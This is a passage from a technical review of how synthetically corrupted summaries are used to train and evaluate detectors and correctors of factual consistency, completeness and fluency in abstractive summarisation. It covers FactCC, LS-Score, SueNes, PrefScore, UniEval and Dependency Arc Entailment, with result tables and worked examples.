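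For the main test, Kryściński and colleagues collected 503 sentences from the output of published summarisers and labelled them themselves, leaving out any that were too garbled to read. For comparison, they trained BERT on two existing datasets with human-written claims: MNLI, which has sentence pairs for natural language inference, and FEVER, which has claims to check against Wikipedia. They removed the neutral examples from both, in which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

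| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 51.51 | 0.09 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 52.07 | 0.09 |
| FactCC | 74.15 | 0.51 |
| FactCCX | 72.88 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged sentences that really are inconsistent, with recall *R*, the share of inconsistent sentences that the detector flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A detector trained only on planted errors found many natural ones, while the models trained on human-written claims did little better than guessing. Kryściński and colleagues suggest this is because news articles differ from the texts in MNLI and FEVER, and because summarisers may make errors that people writing false claims do not.

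FactCC's lead was much smaller on the sentence pairs of Falke and colleagues. It ranked the incorrect summary sentence above the correct one in 30.0% of pairs, compared with 32.4% for their best model and 32.1% for BERT trained on MNLI. The MNLI model trailed by only two points on these single sentences, down from 23 on whole articles. Part of FactCC's advantage in the main test may therefore come from its training on long documents, which MNLI does not contain.

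Which text is corrupted may matter as much as whether the claims are synthetic or human-written. In *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) retrained FactCC on corrupted reference summaries instead of corrupted document sentences. Their version was wrong on 26.8% of pairs, 3.2 points lower than the original.

### How 62 errors shape the scores

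Only 62 of the 503 test sentences are inconsistent. FactCC's balanced accuracy and F1 fit the following counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 inconsistent sentences | 36 | 26 |
| 441 consistent sentences | 43 | 398 |

FactCC missed 42% of the errors, and more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Its plain accuracy was 86.3%, lower than the 87.7% a detector would get by passing everything.

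The F1 of 0.51 depends heavily on this imbalance. If half of the test sentences had been inconsistent and FactCC had made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would have risen from 46% to 86% and its F1 from 0.51 to 0.69, while its balanced accuracy would have stayed the same. But balanced accuracy is imprecise here because half of it depends on just 62 sentences, each worth 0.8 points. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 80%, which is well above the other models' 52% but far too wide to separate FactCC from FactCCX.

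In January 2020 Kryściński and colleagues corrected some labelled examples that they had matched with the wrong articles, and recomputed the scores. This is probably why the published paper gives FactCC a balanced accuracy of 72.65%. The paper also gives FactCC a much higher F1 than before, 0.86, but the increase seems to come from a different way of averaging. F1 equals plain accuracy when it is calculated from the pooled decisions on both classes. The model trained on FEVER gets 0.88 on this measure, more than FactCC, though its balanced accuracy is still 52.07%.

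### Highlights as an aid to annotators

Kryściński and colleagues also tested whether FactCCX's highlights help people check summaries. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 test sentences, half of them inconsistent. The workers rated the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful in about 92% of their responses, and those in the summary sentence in 81%.

Workers who see a highlight may be inclined to approve it, so another group marked the relevant words without seeing the model's highlights. About 65% of the model's highlights fell entirely inside the text a worker had marked, both in the article and in the summary sentence.

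In a third comparison, the highlights cut the average time per judgement from 225 to 178 seconds. Agreement among workers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Kryściński and colleagues call this a 38% increase, but it is 61% of the starting value. Agreement was still low, and the rise doesn't show that the judgements became more accurate, because workers who see the same misleading highlight may make the same mistake.

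### Errors outside the rules

Most of FactCC's mistakes involved commonsense errors by the summarisers. People spot these easily, but Kryściński and colleagues could not see how to write a rule that produces them. They also list errors that depend on several summary sentences, such as coreference errors and events in an impossible order. FactCC checks one summary sentence at a time, so it cannot resolve a pronoun when the name is in an earlier sentence.

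The third weakness, added in the published paper, is that FactCC often misjudges sentences that reword the article heavily or draw on distant parts of it. This fits its low balanced accuracy of 54.11% on summaries from XSum.

The examples printed with the paper show how these mistakes relate to the training data:

| Article | Summary sentence | FactCC's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's lawyer calls the allegations "completely unsubstantiated". | The lawyer says the charges are baseless. | False alarm |
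| A television series became a hit in 1979, ran until 1985 and was among the most popular of its time. | The series ran from 1979 to 1985 and was among the most popular shows. | False alarm |
| North Korea accuses Mexico of illegally holding one of its cargo ships. | North Korea accused Mexico of using one of its cargo ships. | Missed error |

The false alarms are summaries that reword the source freely or combine several of its sentences, which none of the positive training examples did. The missed error is a wrong main verb, a kind of error that none of the corruptions produce.

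Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) made a similar criticism of this approach in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. They argued that rules can hardly simulate every type of error, and that neither document sentences nor reference summaries resemble a summariser's output. They concluded that detectors trained this way have a very limited effect in real use. That conclusion seems too harsh for summaries that stay close to the article, since FactCC found more than half of the errors in its CNN/DailyMail test.

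### Correctors trained on swaps

Several teams used similar swaps in 2020 to train correctors, which read a document and a summary and write a repaired summary. Training pairs are easy to make because the original summary is the correct repair for the corrupted one. A corrector can also serve as a detector if any summary it changes is counted as inconsistent.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, took 287,227 reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail and corrupted 30% of them, to match an earlier estimate of how often summarisers make factual errors. In each of these, they changed one name, number, date or pronoun. For example, one article about illness on a cruise ship mentions 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers, and they changed "100 passengers and crew members" in its summary to "95 passengers and crew members". A new name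 had to be of the same type as the old one, so a person's name could not be replaced with a city's. They then trained the summariser BART to restore the original version of each corrupted summary and to copy the others unchanged.

They tested the corrector on planted errors and on FactCC's 503 sentences:

| Outcome | Planted-error test | Natural-error test |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent texts that the corrector changed | 95% of 5,780 | 31% of 62 |
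| Inconsistent texts that it repaired | 62% of 5,780 | 18% of 62 |
| Consistent texts that it changed | 26% of 5,710 | 9% of 441 |

This measures transfer unusually directly, because the same model was tested on both planted and natural errors. It reacted to almost every planted error but to fewer than a third of the 62 natural ones, and it repaired only 11 of the 62. The gap in repairs may be larger than it looks, because a repair of a planted error had to match the reference summary word for word, while a repair of a natural error only had to make the summary consistent.

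Cao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their training set do not represent the variety of errors that summarisers make. This is probably part of the explanation, but the corrector also changed far fewer of the consistent texts in the natural test, perhaps partly because these were single sentences, with fewer names and numbers to change than a full reference summary. The corrector may also have been less likely to edit machine-written text in general, and it has no threshold that a user could lower to make it edit more often.

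The individual corrections show what a corrector trained on swaps can and can't fix. One summary listed Valerie Braham among the dead in a terror attack, and the corrector rightly replaced her name with that of her husband, Philippe. Another said that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". According to the article, 147 people died and 19 were in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but left in the 142 students, because it was trained only to replace phrases and this one had to be deleted. It also changed "Slager" to "Michael Slager" in a sentence about a police officer that was already correct. A detector that flags every sentence the corrector changes would wrongly flag this one.

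Because the test set was lopsided, Cao and colleagues also overestimated how well the corrector worked as a detector. In the first published version of their paper, they reported an accuracy of 83.10%, compared it with FactCC's 74.15%, and called the corrector more reliable. But the 83.10% seems to have been plain accuracy, and passing every sentence would score 87.7% on that measure. A revised version reports a balanced accuracy of 66.46%, below FactCC's, and drops the claim. The counts in the table above imply an even lower balanced accuracy, about 61%.

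Zhu and colleagues trained their corrector on 3 million examples made from CNN/DailyMail by entity swaps and back-translation. Crowd workers compared summaries by an older summariser, BottomUp, before and after correction. They found the corrected version more accurate in 42.3% of judgements, less accurate in 15.0%, and no different in the rest. The gain was smaller for the stronger summariser UniLM, where they found the corrected version more accurate in 31.2% of judgements and less accurate in 20.4%. The workers saw only summaries that the corrector had changed, so these figures don't show how many errors it missed. Zhu and colleagues also measured the improvement with their retrained FactCC, but that score is weak evidence because both the corrector and FactCC had learned from entity swaps. They also found that FactCC performed worse when it was trained on one summary dataset and used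 on another.

Corrupting reference summaries gives training examples that look more like real summaries, but any unsupported facts in the references then count as correct. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports this problem with HERMAN, a detector of wrong quantities such as numbers and dates. According to Huang and colleagues, HERMAN was trained with XSum reference summaries as positives and the same summaries with their quantities replaced as negatives. When HERMAN was used to choose among a summariser's candidate summaries, human judges still found its choices more faithful than the summariser's own. Picking the shortest candidate also worked well if the user did not need specific quantities in the summary.

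It is possible to train a corrector without planting any errors. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization*, blanked out the names and numbers in reference summaries and trained a model called SpanFact to find the missing words in the source document. One version fills a single blank at a time, and the other blanks out every name and number at once and fills them in order. Both took the same test as the corrector by Cao and colleagues:

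| Corrector | Training method | Natural errors repaired, of 62 | Consistent sentences made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns | 11 | 5 |
| SpanFact, one blank at a time | Blanked names and numbers | 18 | 3 |
| SpanFact, all blanks at once | Blanked names and numbers | 16 | 4 |

Each team judged its own repairs, and a difference of five to seven sentences is small. Still, SpanFact did at least as well without being trained on any false summaries, so the planted errors seem to have added little here. SpanFact is also limited to replacing names and numbers, so it could not repair the sentence about North Korea's cargo ship, where the wrong word is a verb.

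## Deletion, truncation and mixed damage for scoring overall quality, 2020 to 2022

FactCC and the correctors of 2020 address only false statements. A summary with no false statements can still be garbled, padded or missing the main point. Starting in 2020, several teams built detectors that score overall quality. They took reference summaries as good examples and made bad ones by deleting, adding, replacing or reordering words and sentences. Unlike the name swaps and negations used for FactCC, deletion can ruin a summary without making any statement in it false.

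### LS-Score

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*, introduced LS-Score, which adds a semantic score to a linguistic one. For the semantic score, BERT turns the source document *d* and the summary *x* into one vector each, *h*(*d*) and *h*(*x*). The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction:

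*S*(*x*) = cos(*h*(*d*), *h*(*x*))

The linguistic score depends on the summary alone. At each of its *n* positions, the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ to the token that stands there, and the score is the average logarithm:

*L*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The total is LS(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + 0.01 *L*(*x*).

Wu and colleagues made three negatives from each reference summary:

- **Deletion:** they removed 20% of the words at random.
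- **Addition:** they inserted sentences from the source document, after excluding those most similar to the summary.
- **Disorder:** they changed the order of the sentences, or of the words within a sentence.

They decided against deleting whole sentences because the reference summaries were too short. Those in Newsroom, a large collection of news articles with summaries, average 1.43 sentences. The added sentences come from the source document, so they are true to it and their only fault is that they pad the summary. In one example, about a dog that does a trick with a ball, the added information is that the dog loves playing with balls.

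The ranking loss compares each original *r* with each damaged version *r*′:

loss = max(0, 1 − (LS(*r*) − LS(*r*′)))

Suppose the original has *S* = 0.9 and *L* = −2, for a total of 0.88, and the damaged version has *S* = 0.5 and *L* = −6, for a total of 0.44. The gap is 0.44, so the loss is 0.56. The loss reaches zero only when the original's total is at least 1 higher than the damaged version's.

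Wu and colleagues tested the detector on 420 Newsroom summaries from seven summarisers. Three people rated each summary, and the table gives Spearman correlations with their ratings.

| Measure | Coherence | Fluency | Informativeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| BERT similarity to the document, untrained | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT with a linear layer, same negatives | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
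| LS-Score | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LS-Score trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Training on crudely damaged summaries evidently helped with real ones, since the untrained similarity score does much worse. The detector's design also mattered. The version with a linear layer was trained on the same negatives but scored the summary's representation without comparing it with the document, and its correlation with informativeness is less than half of LS-Score's.

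The results were weaker on 1,996 machine summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, where LS-Score had a correlation of 0.33 with overall quality and 0.27 with grammar. Training it on Newsroom instead lowered these to 0.29 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues wrote that this version still beat every other measure, but one version of BERTScore, which compares a summary with its reference summary by word meanings, did slightly better on grammar, at 0.20.

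### SueNes and graded labels

Bao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *SueNes*, trained the detector to predict how much they had damaged a summary, whereas a ranking loss only trains it to score damaged summaries below the original. They inserted, deleted or replaced either words or sentences, and trained a separate detector for each of the six combinations. The inserted and replacement text came from other summaries, so it usually had nothing to do with the article, unlike the text added in LS-Score.

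Each reference summary produced five damaged versions. The label *y* of a damaged summary is the share of the text left intact, counted in characters for sentence edits and in tokens for word edits, and the undamaged summary has the label 1. BERT reads the document and the summary together, and a final layer gives a score *f*(*d*, *s*) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error:

loss = (*f*(*d*, *s*) − *y*)²

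Here is a four-sentence summary of the invented article about Marlow Bay's swimming pool:

> Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's pool. The council cannot afford the repair. The pool will close on 1 June. School swimming lessons will move to Harwick.

The sentences have 56, 37, 30 and 45 characters, or 168 in total, excluding the spaces between sentences. They contain 30 words, counting each word as one token.

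| Deleted text | Left intact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 168 of 168 characters | 1.00 |
| Sentence about the cracks | 112 of 168 characters | 0.67 |
| Sentence about the repair | 131 of 168 characters | 0.78 |
| Sentence about the closure | 138 of 168 characters | 0.82 |
| Sentence about school lessons | 123 of 168 characters | 0.73 |
| Last two sentences | 93 of 168 characters | 0.55 |
| The word "swimming" | 29 of 30 words | 0.97 |
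| The word "cannot" | 29 of 30 words | 0.97 |
| Nine words at random | 21 of 30 words | 0.70 |

The closure is the main news, but its sentence is the shortest, so the summary without it gets the highest label among summaries missing a sentence. If the detector gives 0.9 both to this summary and to the one without the school lessons, the loss is about 0.006 for the missing closure and 0.03 for the missing lessons. Training therefore pushes the detector to treat the missing lessons as the more serious omission. The word labels have the same flaw. Deleting "swimming" leaves the summary fluent and true, but deleting "cannot" leaves "The council afford the repair", which is ungrammatical and suggests the opposite of what happened.

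This problem would be worse if the sentences came from the article, because a reference summary already leaves out most unimportant material. But more training data won't correct it, since the label depends only on length. A detector could also predict the label fairly well just by giving short summaries low scores, because sentence deletion leaves the remaining sentences intact. Bao and colleagues did not compare their detectors with a simple measure of length.

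Other ways of scoring completeness take importance into account. For *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, annotators listed the key points that an ideal summary should include, and a summary's completeness is the share of those points it contains. If the key points about the pool are the cracks, the cost and the closure, a summary that leaves out only the closure scores 2/3, and one that leaves out only the lessons scores 1. *OmitEHR* (2026), a detector of omissions in summaries of hospital records, uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate the probability that a clinician would include each source sentence. It then looks for the most important sentences that the new summary does not cover.

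### Sentence deletion for content, word deletion for language

Bao and colleagues trained their detectors on US legislative bills, scientific papers and patents, then tested them on news summaries. They used three sets of human ratings:

- **TAC2010:** 43 summarisers, each covering 46 topics with ten articles per topic.
- **Newsroom:** the ratings used to test LS-Score.
- **RealSumm:** summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 14 abstractive and 11 extractive summarisers, rated for content only.

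Deletion worked better than insertion or replacement, and for content, deleting sentences worked best. The table gives Spearman correlations, computed for each article or topic and then averaged. BLANC and SUPERT are earlier measures that don't need a reference summary. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with its source text, and SUPERT compares the summary with an automatically built stand-in reference.

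| Measure | TAC2010 | Newsroom, informativeness | Newsroom, relevance | RealSumm, abstractive | RealSumm, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion, bills | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Sentence deletion, papers | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Sentence deletion, patents | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| BLANC | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| SUPERT | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
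| ROUGE-1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

For language, the best strategy was to delete words.

| Measure | TAC2010, linguistic quality | Newsroom, coherence | Newsroom, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion, bills | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Word deletion, papers | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Word deletion, patents | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| BLANC | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| SUPERT | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
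| ROUGE-1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Bao and colleagues' explanation is that deleting a sentence removes a block of information but leaves the grammar intact, while deleting a word breaks the grammar but the surrounding words still convey most of the content.

The evidence is much stronger for language than for content. On language, all three word-deletion detectors clearly beat BLANC and SUPERT, both on TAC2010 and on fluency. On content, the claim to beat the earlier measures depends on picking the best of the three detectors in each column, and the best one varies by column. Two of the three do worse than both BLANC and SUPERT on TAC2010 content. Bao and colleagues also identified the best strategy from its results on these same ratings, so the correlations look somewhat better than they would on new data.

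ROUGE-1 does nearly twice as well as the best SueNes detector on RealSumm's abstractive summaries, but less than half as well on Newsroom. Unlike the detector, ROUGE uses a reference summary. This helps on RealSumm, where the raters also used the reference summary, counting how much of its content each machine summary contained. It helps less on Newsroom, where most reference summaries are only one sentence long and give ROUGE little to compare.

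No measure does well on extractive summaries, and the SueNes detector trained on bills has almost no correlation with the ratings. The follow-up study *PrefScore* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an explanation from the RealSumm paper, which found that the annotators agreed less about these summaries. That would also lower the correlation for ROUGE, which reaches only 0.22. The way SueNes is trained may be part of the reason too. Extractive summarisers copy whole sentences, so their summaries differ mainly in which sentences they keep, and the SueNes label contains no information about that.

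### Combining kinds of damage

With SueNes, a user needs one detector for content and another for language. For PrefScore, the same research group trained a single detector on mixed damage. They damaged each summary repeatedly, each time choosing at random whether to delete a sentence, replace a sentence, delete a word or reorder the text. Each version is worse than the one before it.

They also dropped the fractional labels. If *f* is the detector's score, the probability that it prefers the original *s* to a damaged version *s*′ is

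*p* = exp(*f*(*d*, *s*)) / (exp(*f*(*d*, *s*)) + exp(*f*(*d*, *s*′)))

and the loss is −log *p*. This avoids claiming that a summary without its main point is 82% intact. However, the loss compares each damaged version only with the original, so it does not use the order among the damaged versions.

When trained on the same three kinds of document, PrefScore did about as well as the specialised SueNes detectors on both content and fluency. On TAC2010, its content correlations were 0.46 for bills, 0.47 for papers and 0.42 for patents, and its fluency correlations were between 0.37 and 0.43. Training on CNN/DailyMail raised the content correlation to 0.59 but left fluency at 0.43. Bao and colleagues, who had not tried training on news, had called the effect of the training domain very small. Training on similar documents seems to matter more for judging content than for judging fluency, because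 broken grammar is much the same in any domain.

The PrefScore team could not get the published LS-Score code to work on other datasets, so they built their own version and trained it on PrefScore's negatives. On RealSumm's abstractive summaries, this version scored 0.31 after training on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.38 for PrefScore. LS-Score encodes the document and the summary separately, whereas PrefScore encodes them together and can match individual words between them.

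*RISE* (Uthus and Ni, 2022) compared individual kinds of damage more directly. Its detector learns to pick the right summary for a document from a set that also contains summaries of other documents and damaged copies of the right one. Uthus and Ni trained it on CNN/DailyMail and measured Kendall's tau between its ranking of the 16 summarisers in SummEval and the experts' ranking.

| Damaged copies | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
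|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Swapped entities | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Dropped words (20%) | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Shuffled words | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Dropped characters | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Antonyms | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Swapped entities and dropped words | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

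Dropping words helps here too, and works best when combined with swapping entities. Shuffling words, dropping characters and substituting antonyms give slightly or clearly worse results than using no damaged copies, though all three helped when the training data were dialogues or groups of news articles. Entity swaps raised the correlation for coherence but lowered the one for consistency from 0.68 to 0.47, which is unexpected because they create false statements. Sixteen summarisers form only 120 pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order changes tau by about 0.02, and small differences in the table mean little. The drop for consistency is much larger, and suggests that a corruption does not always improve scoring of the quality it was designed for.

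### UniEval

Instead of mixing all damage into one score, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, made separate negatives for each of the four SummEval dimensions. Their detector, UniEval, is the language model T5-large, trained to answer a yes/no question about a summary. Changing the question changes the dimension it scores. The score is the share of probability that goes to "Yes":

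score = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

| Dimension | How the negatives are made | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | One sentence replaced with one from a similar summary | Summary and document |
| Consistency | Antonyms, changed numbers, replaced entities, pruned phrases | Summary and document |
| Fluency | A stretch of about five words repeated, deleted or shuffled | Summary |
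| Relevance | Several sentences replaced with ones from similar summaries | Summary and reference summary |

UniEval uses 30,000 examples for each dimension, made from CNN/DailyMail, and half of them are negative. Its relevance score requires a reference summary, so it cannot give all four scores for an article that lacks one.

Before this training, the model learned from 185,523 examples of related tasks, including NLI, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and answering yes/no questions about a passage. It then learned the dimensions one after another, in the order coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. Each time, Zhong and colleagues mixed in 20% of the data from the earlier dimensions so that the model would not forget them. They also trained four detectors on one dimension each and tested each of these on all four. The Spearman correlations with the SummEval experts were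 as follows:

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence negatives only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Consistency negatives only | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Fluency negatives only | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Relevance negatives only | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| All four in sequence | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| All four, without the related tasks | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
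| BARTScore | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Each of the four detectors trained on a single dimension is the best of the four at scoring that dimension. Unlike in the RISE experiment, corrupting facts helps most with consistency. But the detectors for coherence and relevance are hard to tell apart, probably because both learned to detect sentences from another summary.

The full model also beats BARTScore, which uses the probability that the summariser BART assigns to a text and is not trained on damaged summaries. More than half of this lead disappears when UniEval is trained without the related tasks. Many examples in those tasks were labelled by people, so the synthetic negatives explain only part of the lead. NLI matters most for consistency. Without it, the consistency detector's correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.42.

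Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels are wrong. Deleting an unimportant stretch of words may leave a sentence fluent, as with "swimming" in the pool summary, but they always label the result as not fluent.

### Truncation

Cutting off the end of a summary is the simplest form of deletion, and it can leave the summary faithful but incomplete. The shortened summary is then a valid negative example for completeness, but labelling it unfaithful would be wrong and would teach a detector to reject short, accurate summaries.

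Truncating a summary between sentences isolates missing content better than random deletion does. Random deletion can also damage coherence by removing the first mention of something that later sentences refer to, while cutting the end leaves those earlier mentions in place. Truncating within a sentence isolates missing content less well because it usually breaks the grammar and can make a statement false, as when "The pool will close unless the government pays" becomes "The pool will close".

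The detectors above learned from random deletion. Training on summaries with the end cut off appears to be untried, though catching an unfinished sentence may not require a trained detector. *The Summary Loop* (2021), which presents a summariser trained without reference summaries, uses a fixed rule instead. The summariser loses two points from its training score if it reaches the length limit without producing an end token.

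*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does use truncation as a test. It cut more and more words from the end of CNN/DailyMail reference summaries and checked whether automatic scores fell each time. UniEval's overall score, the average of its four dimensions, failed this test, as did ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and some versions of BERTScore and BARTScore. With BERTScore, the remaining words matched the references better as the summary got shorter, which cancelled out the penalty for missing content. UniEval probably failed because its relevance negatives contain replaced sentences, so its training never required it to detect missing content.

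UniEval's overall score is no better at penalising excess. When He and colleagues submitted the entire source article as its own summary, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the reference summaries. A text that contained no news and only stated that it was coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.91.

*Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to represent texts by their facts, in a way that rewards keeping nearly all of them. The model thus learned to treat completeness as part of agreement with the source. On SummEval, the correlation between its similarity scores and the experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 before this training to 0.02 after it. Every summary leaves out most of its source document, so the model may have penalised faithful summaries for their omissions.

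Missing content is hard to detect, even for models trained to find it. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022), a detector trained on short chats found 64% of the words omitted from summaries of similar chats but 37% of those omitted from summaries of meetings. One trained on email threads found 59% for emails and 21% for meetings.

The basic difficulty, according to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), is that an omitted fact, unlike a false claim, leaves nothing in the summary to check. The paper's method therefore changes the source document instead of the summary. To test whether a summary of the pool article includes the closing date, one would change 1 June to 1 July in the article and compare the probability a language model assigns to the same summary before and after. The probability should fall sharply if the summary gives the date and hardly change if it doesn't.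 Because the method tests one fact at a time, it gives separate results for a missing closure and a missing detail about school lessons, which a label based on the share of intact text cannot do.

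## The 2021 comparison of synthetic and real errors

In 2021 Goyal and Durrett compared synthetic errors with real ones. They classified samples of both by hand, then trained detectors on two kinds of synthetic data and tested them on human-labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Detectors that classified more than 90% of new synthetic examples correctly did little better than guessing on XSum.

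One synthetic set, Ent-C, is made by swapping names, numbers and pronouns by rule, as in FactCC. The other, Gen-C, comes from the low-ranked outputs of a paraphrase model. Goyal and Durrett illustrate both with a summary about match-fixing at a French football club, "Seven games involving Nimes were investigated last November." The Ent-C example changes November to October, and the Gen-C example reads "Last November, Nimes of games were investigated."

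### Negatives from a paraphrase model

*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) introduced the paraphrase method a year earlier, to create negatives that resemble the mistakes of text generators. A paraphrase model can produce several rewordings of a sentence, ranked by probability. Goyal and Durrett assumed that the top ones mostly keep the meaning and that the bottom ones often lose it. Nobody chooses the errors in advance, so they can include wrong subjects, wrong objects and invented content.

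A low-ranked paraphrase is rarely wrong in every word, so they labelled its parts separately. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and each link is called an arc. In "Seven games were investigated", one arc links "investigated" to its subject, "games". For the bottom three of ten candidates, a program labels the arcs as follows:

- An arc counts as supported if it also occurs in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase of it.
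- An arc that occurs in neither of these but does occur in the top-ranked candidate gets no label, because it may be a valid rewording.
- Every other arc counts as unsupported.

This turned 20,000 sentence pairs into about 520,000 labelled arcs for training, roughly 30% of them unsupported. On 100 sentence pairs that Goyal and Durrett labelled by hand, the program's labels matched theirs 82% of the time. Its errors included rejecting some synonyms and accepting arcs that matched the original sentence but stood in the wrong context.

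They also trained a detector on sentences in which they had swapped words of the same part of speech, and compared the two detectors on four kinds of synthetic test data. The table gives the percentage of arcs that each classified correctly.

| Training data | Swapped words | Paraphrase outputs | Correct synonyms | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 80.0 |
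| Paraphrase outputs | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 74.8 |

The detector trained on swaps was almost perfect on new swaps but scored 29.6% on the synonym test. Every arc in that test is supported, so the detector wrongly rejected about 70% of them. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar wording as an error, which works for swapped words but fails for paraphrases. The detector trained on paraphrases did much better on synonyms and lost only eight points on swaps.

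### Dependency Arc Entailment

The model trained on these labels is called Dependency Arc Entailment, or DAE. Like the basic detector, it reads the source and the summary together and computes a vector for each word. For each arc *a* in the summary, it then joins the vectors for the head word, the dependent word and the type of relation. A linear layer and a softmax turn the result into *p*ₐ, the probability that the source supports the arc. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the labelled arcs.

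In Goyal and Durrett's example, the source reads "Seven games involving Nimes were investigated after Conrad was arrested last November", and the summary reads "Seven games involving Nimes were arrested last November." The summary has five arcs, shown here with invented probabilities from a detector that works well:

| Arc | Relation | Supported by the source? | *p*ₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| games – Seven | Number | Yes | 0.98 |
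| games – Nimes | "Involving" | Yes | 0.95 |
| arrested – games | Subject | No | 0.05 |
| arrested – November | Time | Yes | 0.90 |
| November – last | Modifier | Yes | 0.97 |

The model classifies each arc independently, so it can label "arrested last November", which is true of Conrad, as correct and still label the claim that somebody arrested the games as wrong. The separate labels show a reader where the error is.

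Strictly, one unsupported arc makes the whole summary inconsistent, so the summary's score should be its lowest arc probability. Goyal and Durrett found this rule too unstable in 2020 and averaged the probabilities instead. The average here is 0.77, which is high for a false sentence. Averaging works better for choosing between two similar sentences than for passing or failing a single one. Like other pure consistency measures, DAE ignores omissions, because it checks only the arcs that the summary contains.

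Most labelled datasets have one label per summary and none for arcs. For these, the 2021 study adds a weakly supervised version, DAE-Weak. It relies on the fact that a consistent summary has only supported arcs, while an inconsistent one has at least one unsupported arc. If *P* is the product of all the *p*ₐ in a summary, the loss is

*L* = −log *P* for a consistent summary

*L* = −log(1 − *P*) for an inconsistent summary

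For the five probabilities above, *P* is 0.04, and the loss for this inconsistent summary is also about 0.04. If the model had given the false subject a probability of 0.90, *P* would be 0.73 and the loss 1.3. Lowering any of the five probabilities would then reduce the loss, so the model can't learn from this summary alone that the subject is wrong. That takes many summaries, whereas arc labels identify the error in each one.

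The paraphrase method looked promising in 2020. On the sentence pairs of Falke and colleagues, which contain a CNN/DailyMail summariser's natural errors, DAE scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of cases, about the same as human accuracy (83.9%) and well above FactCC's 70.0%. The arc labels were important, since a detector trained on similar paraphrase data with one label per sentence reached 73.9%. However, the same pretrained encoder reached 82.0% after training on MNLI's human-written claims, so the paraphrase errors may have added little beyond ordinary inference data.

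### The errors side by side

Goyal and Durrett examined 100 machine summaries from XSum, 50 from CNN/DailyMail and 50 from each synthetic set. They classified each error as extrinsic, intrinsic or other (such as noise or bad grammar). For extrinsic and intrinsic errors, they also recorded whether the error concerned a named entity, an event or another noun phrase.

About 60% of the errors that the summariser BART made on XSum were extrinsic, and a third were intrinsic. Errors were rarer on CNN/DailyMail, and 93% of them were intrinsic. They mostly arose when the summariser shortened a sentence badly or fused two sentences into one, similar to how the sentence about the arrested games combines an investigation with an arrest.

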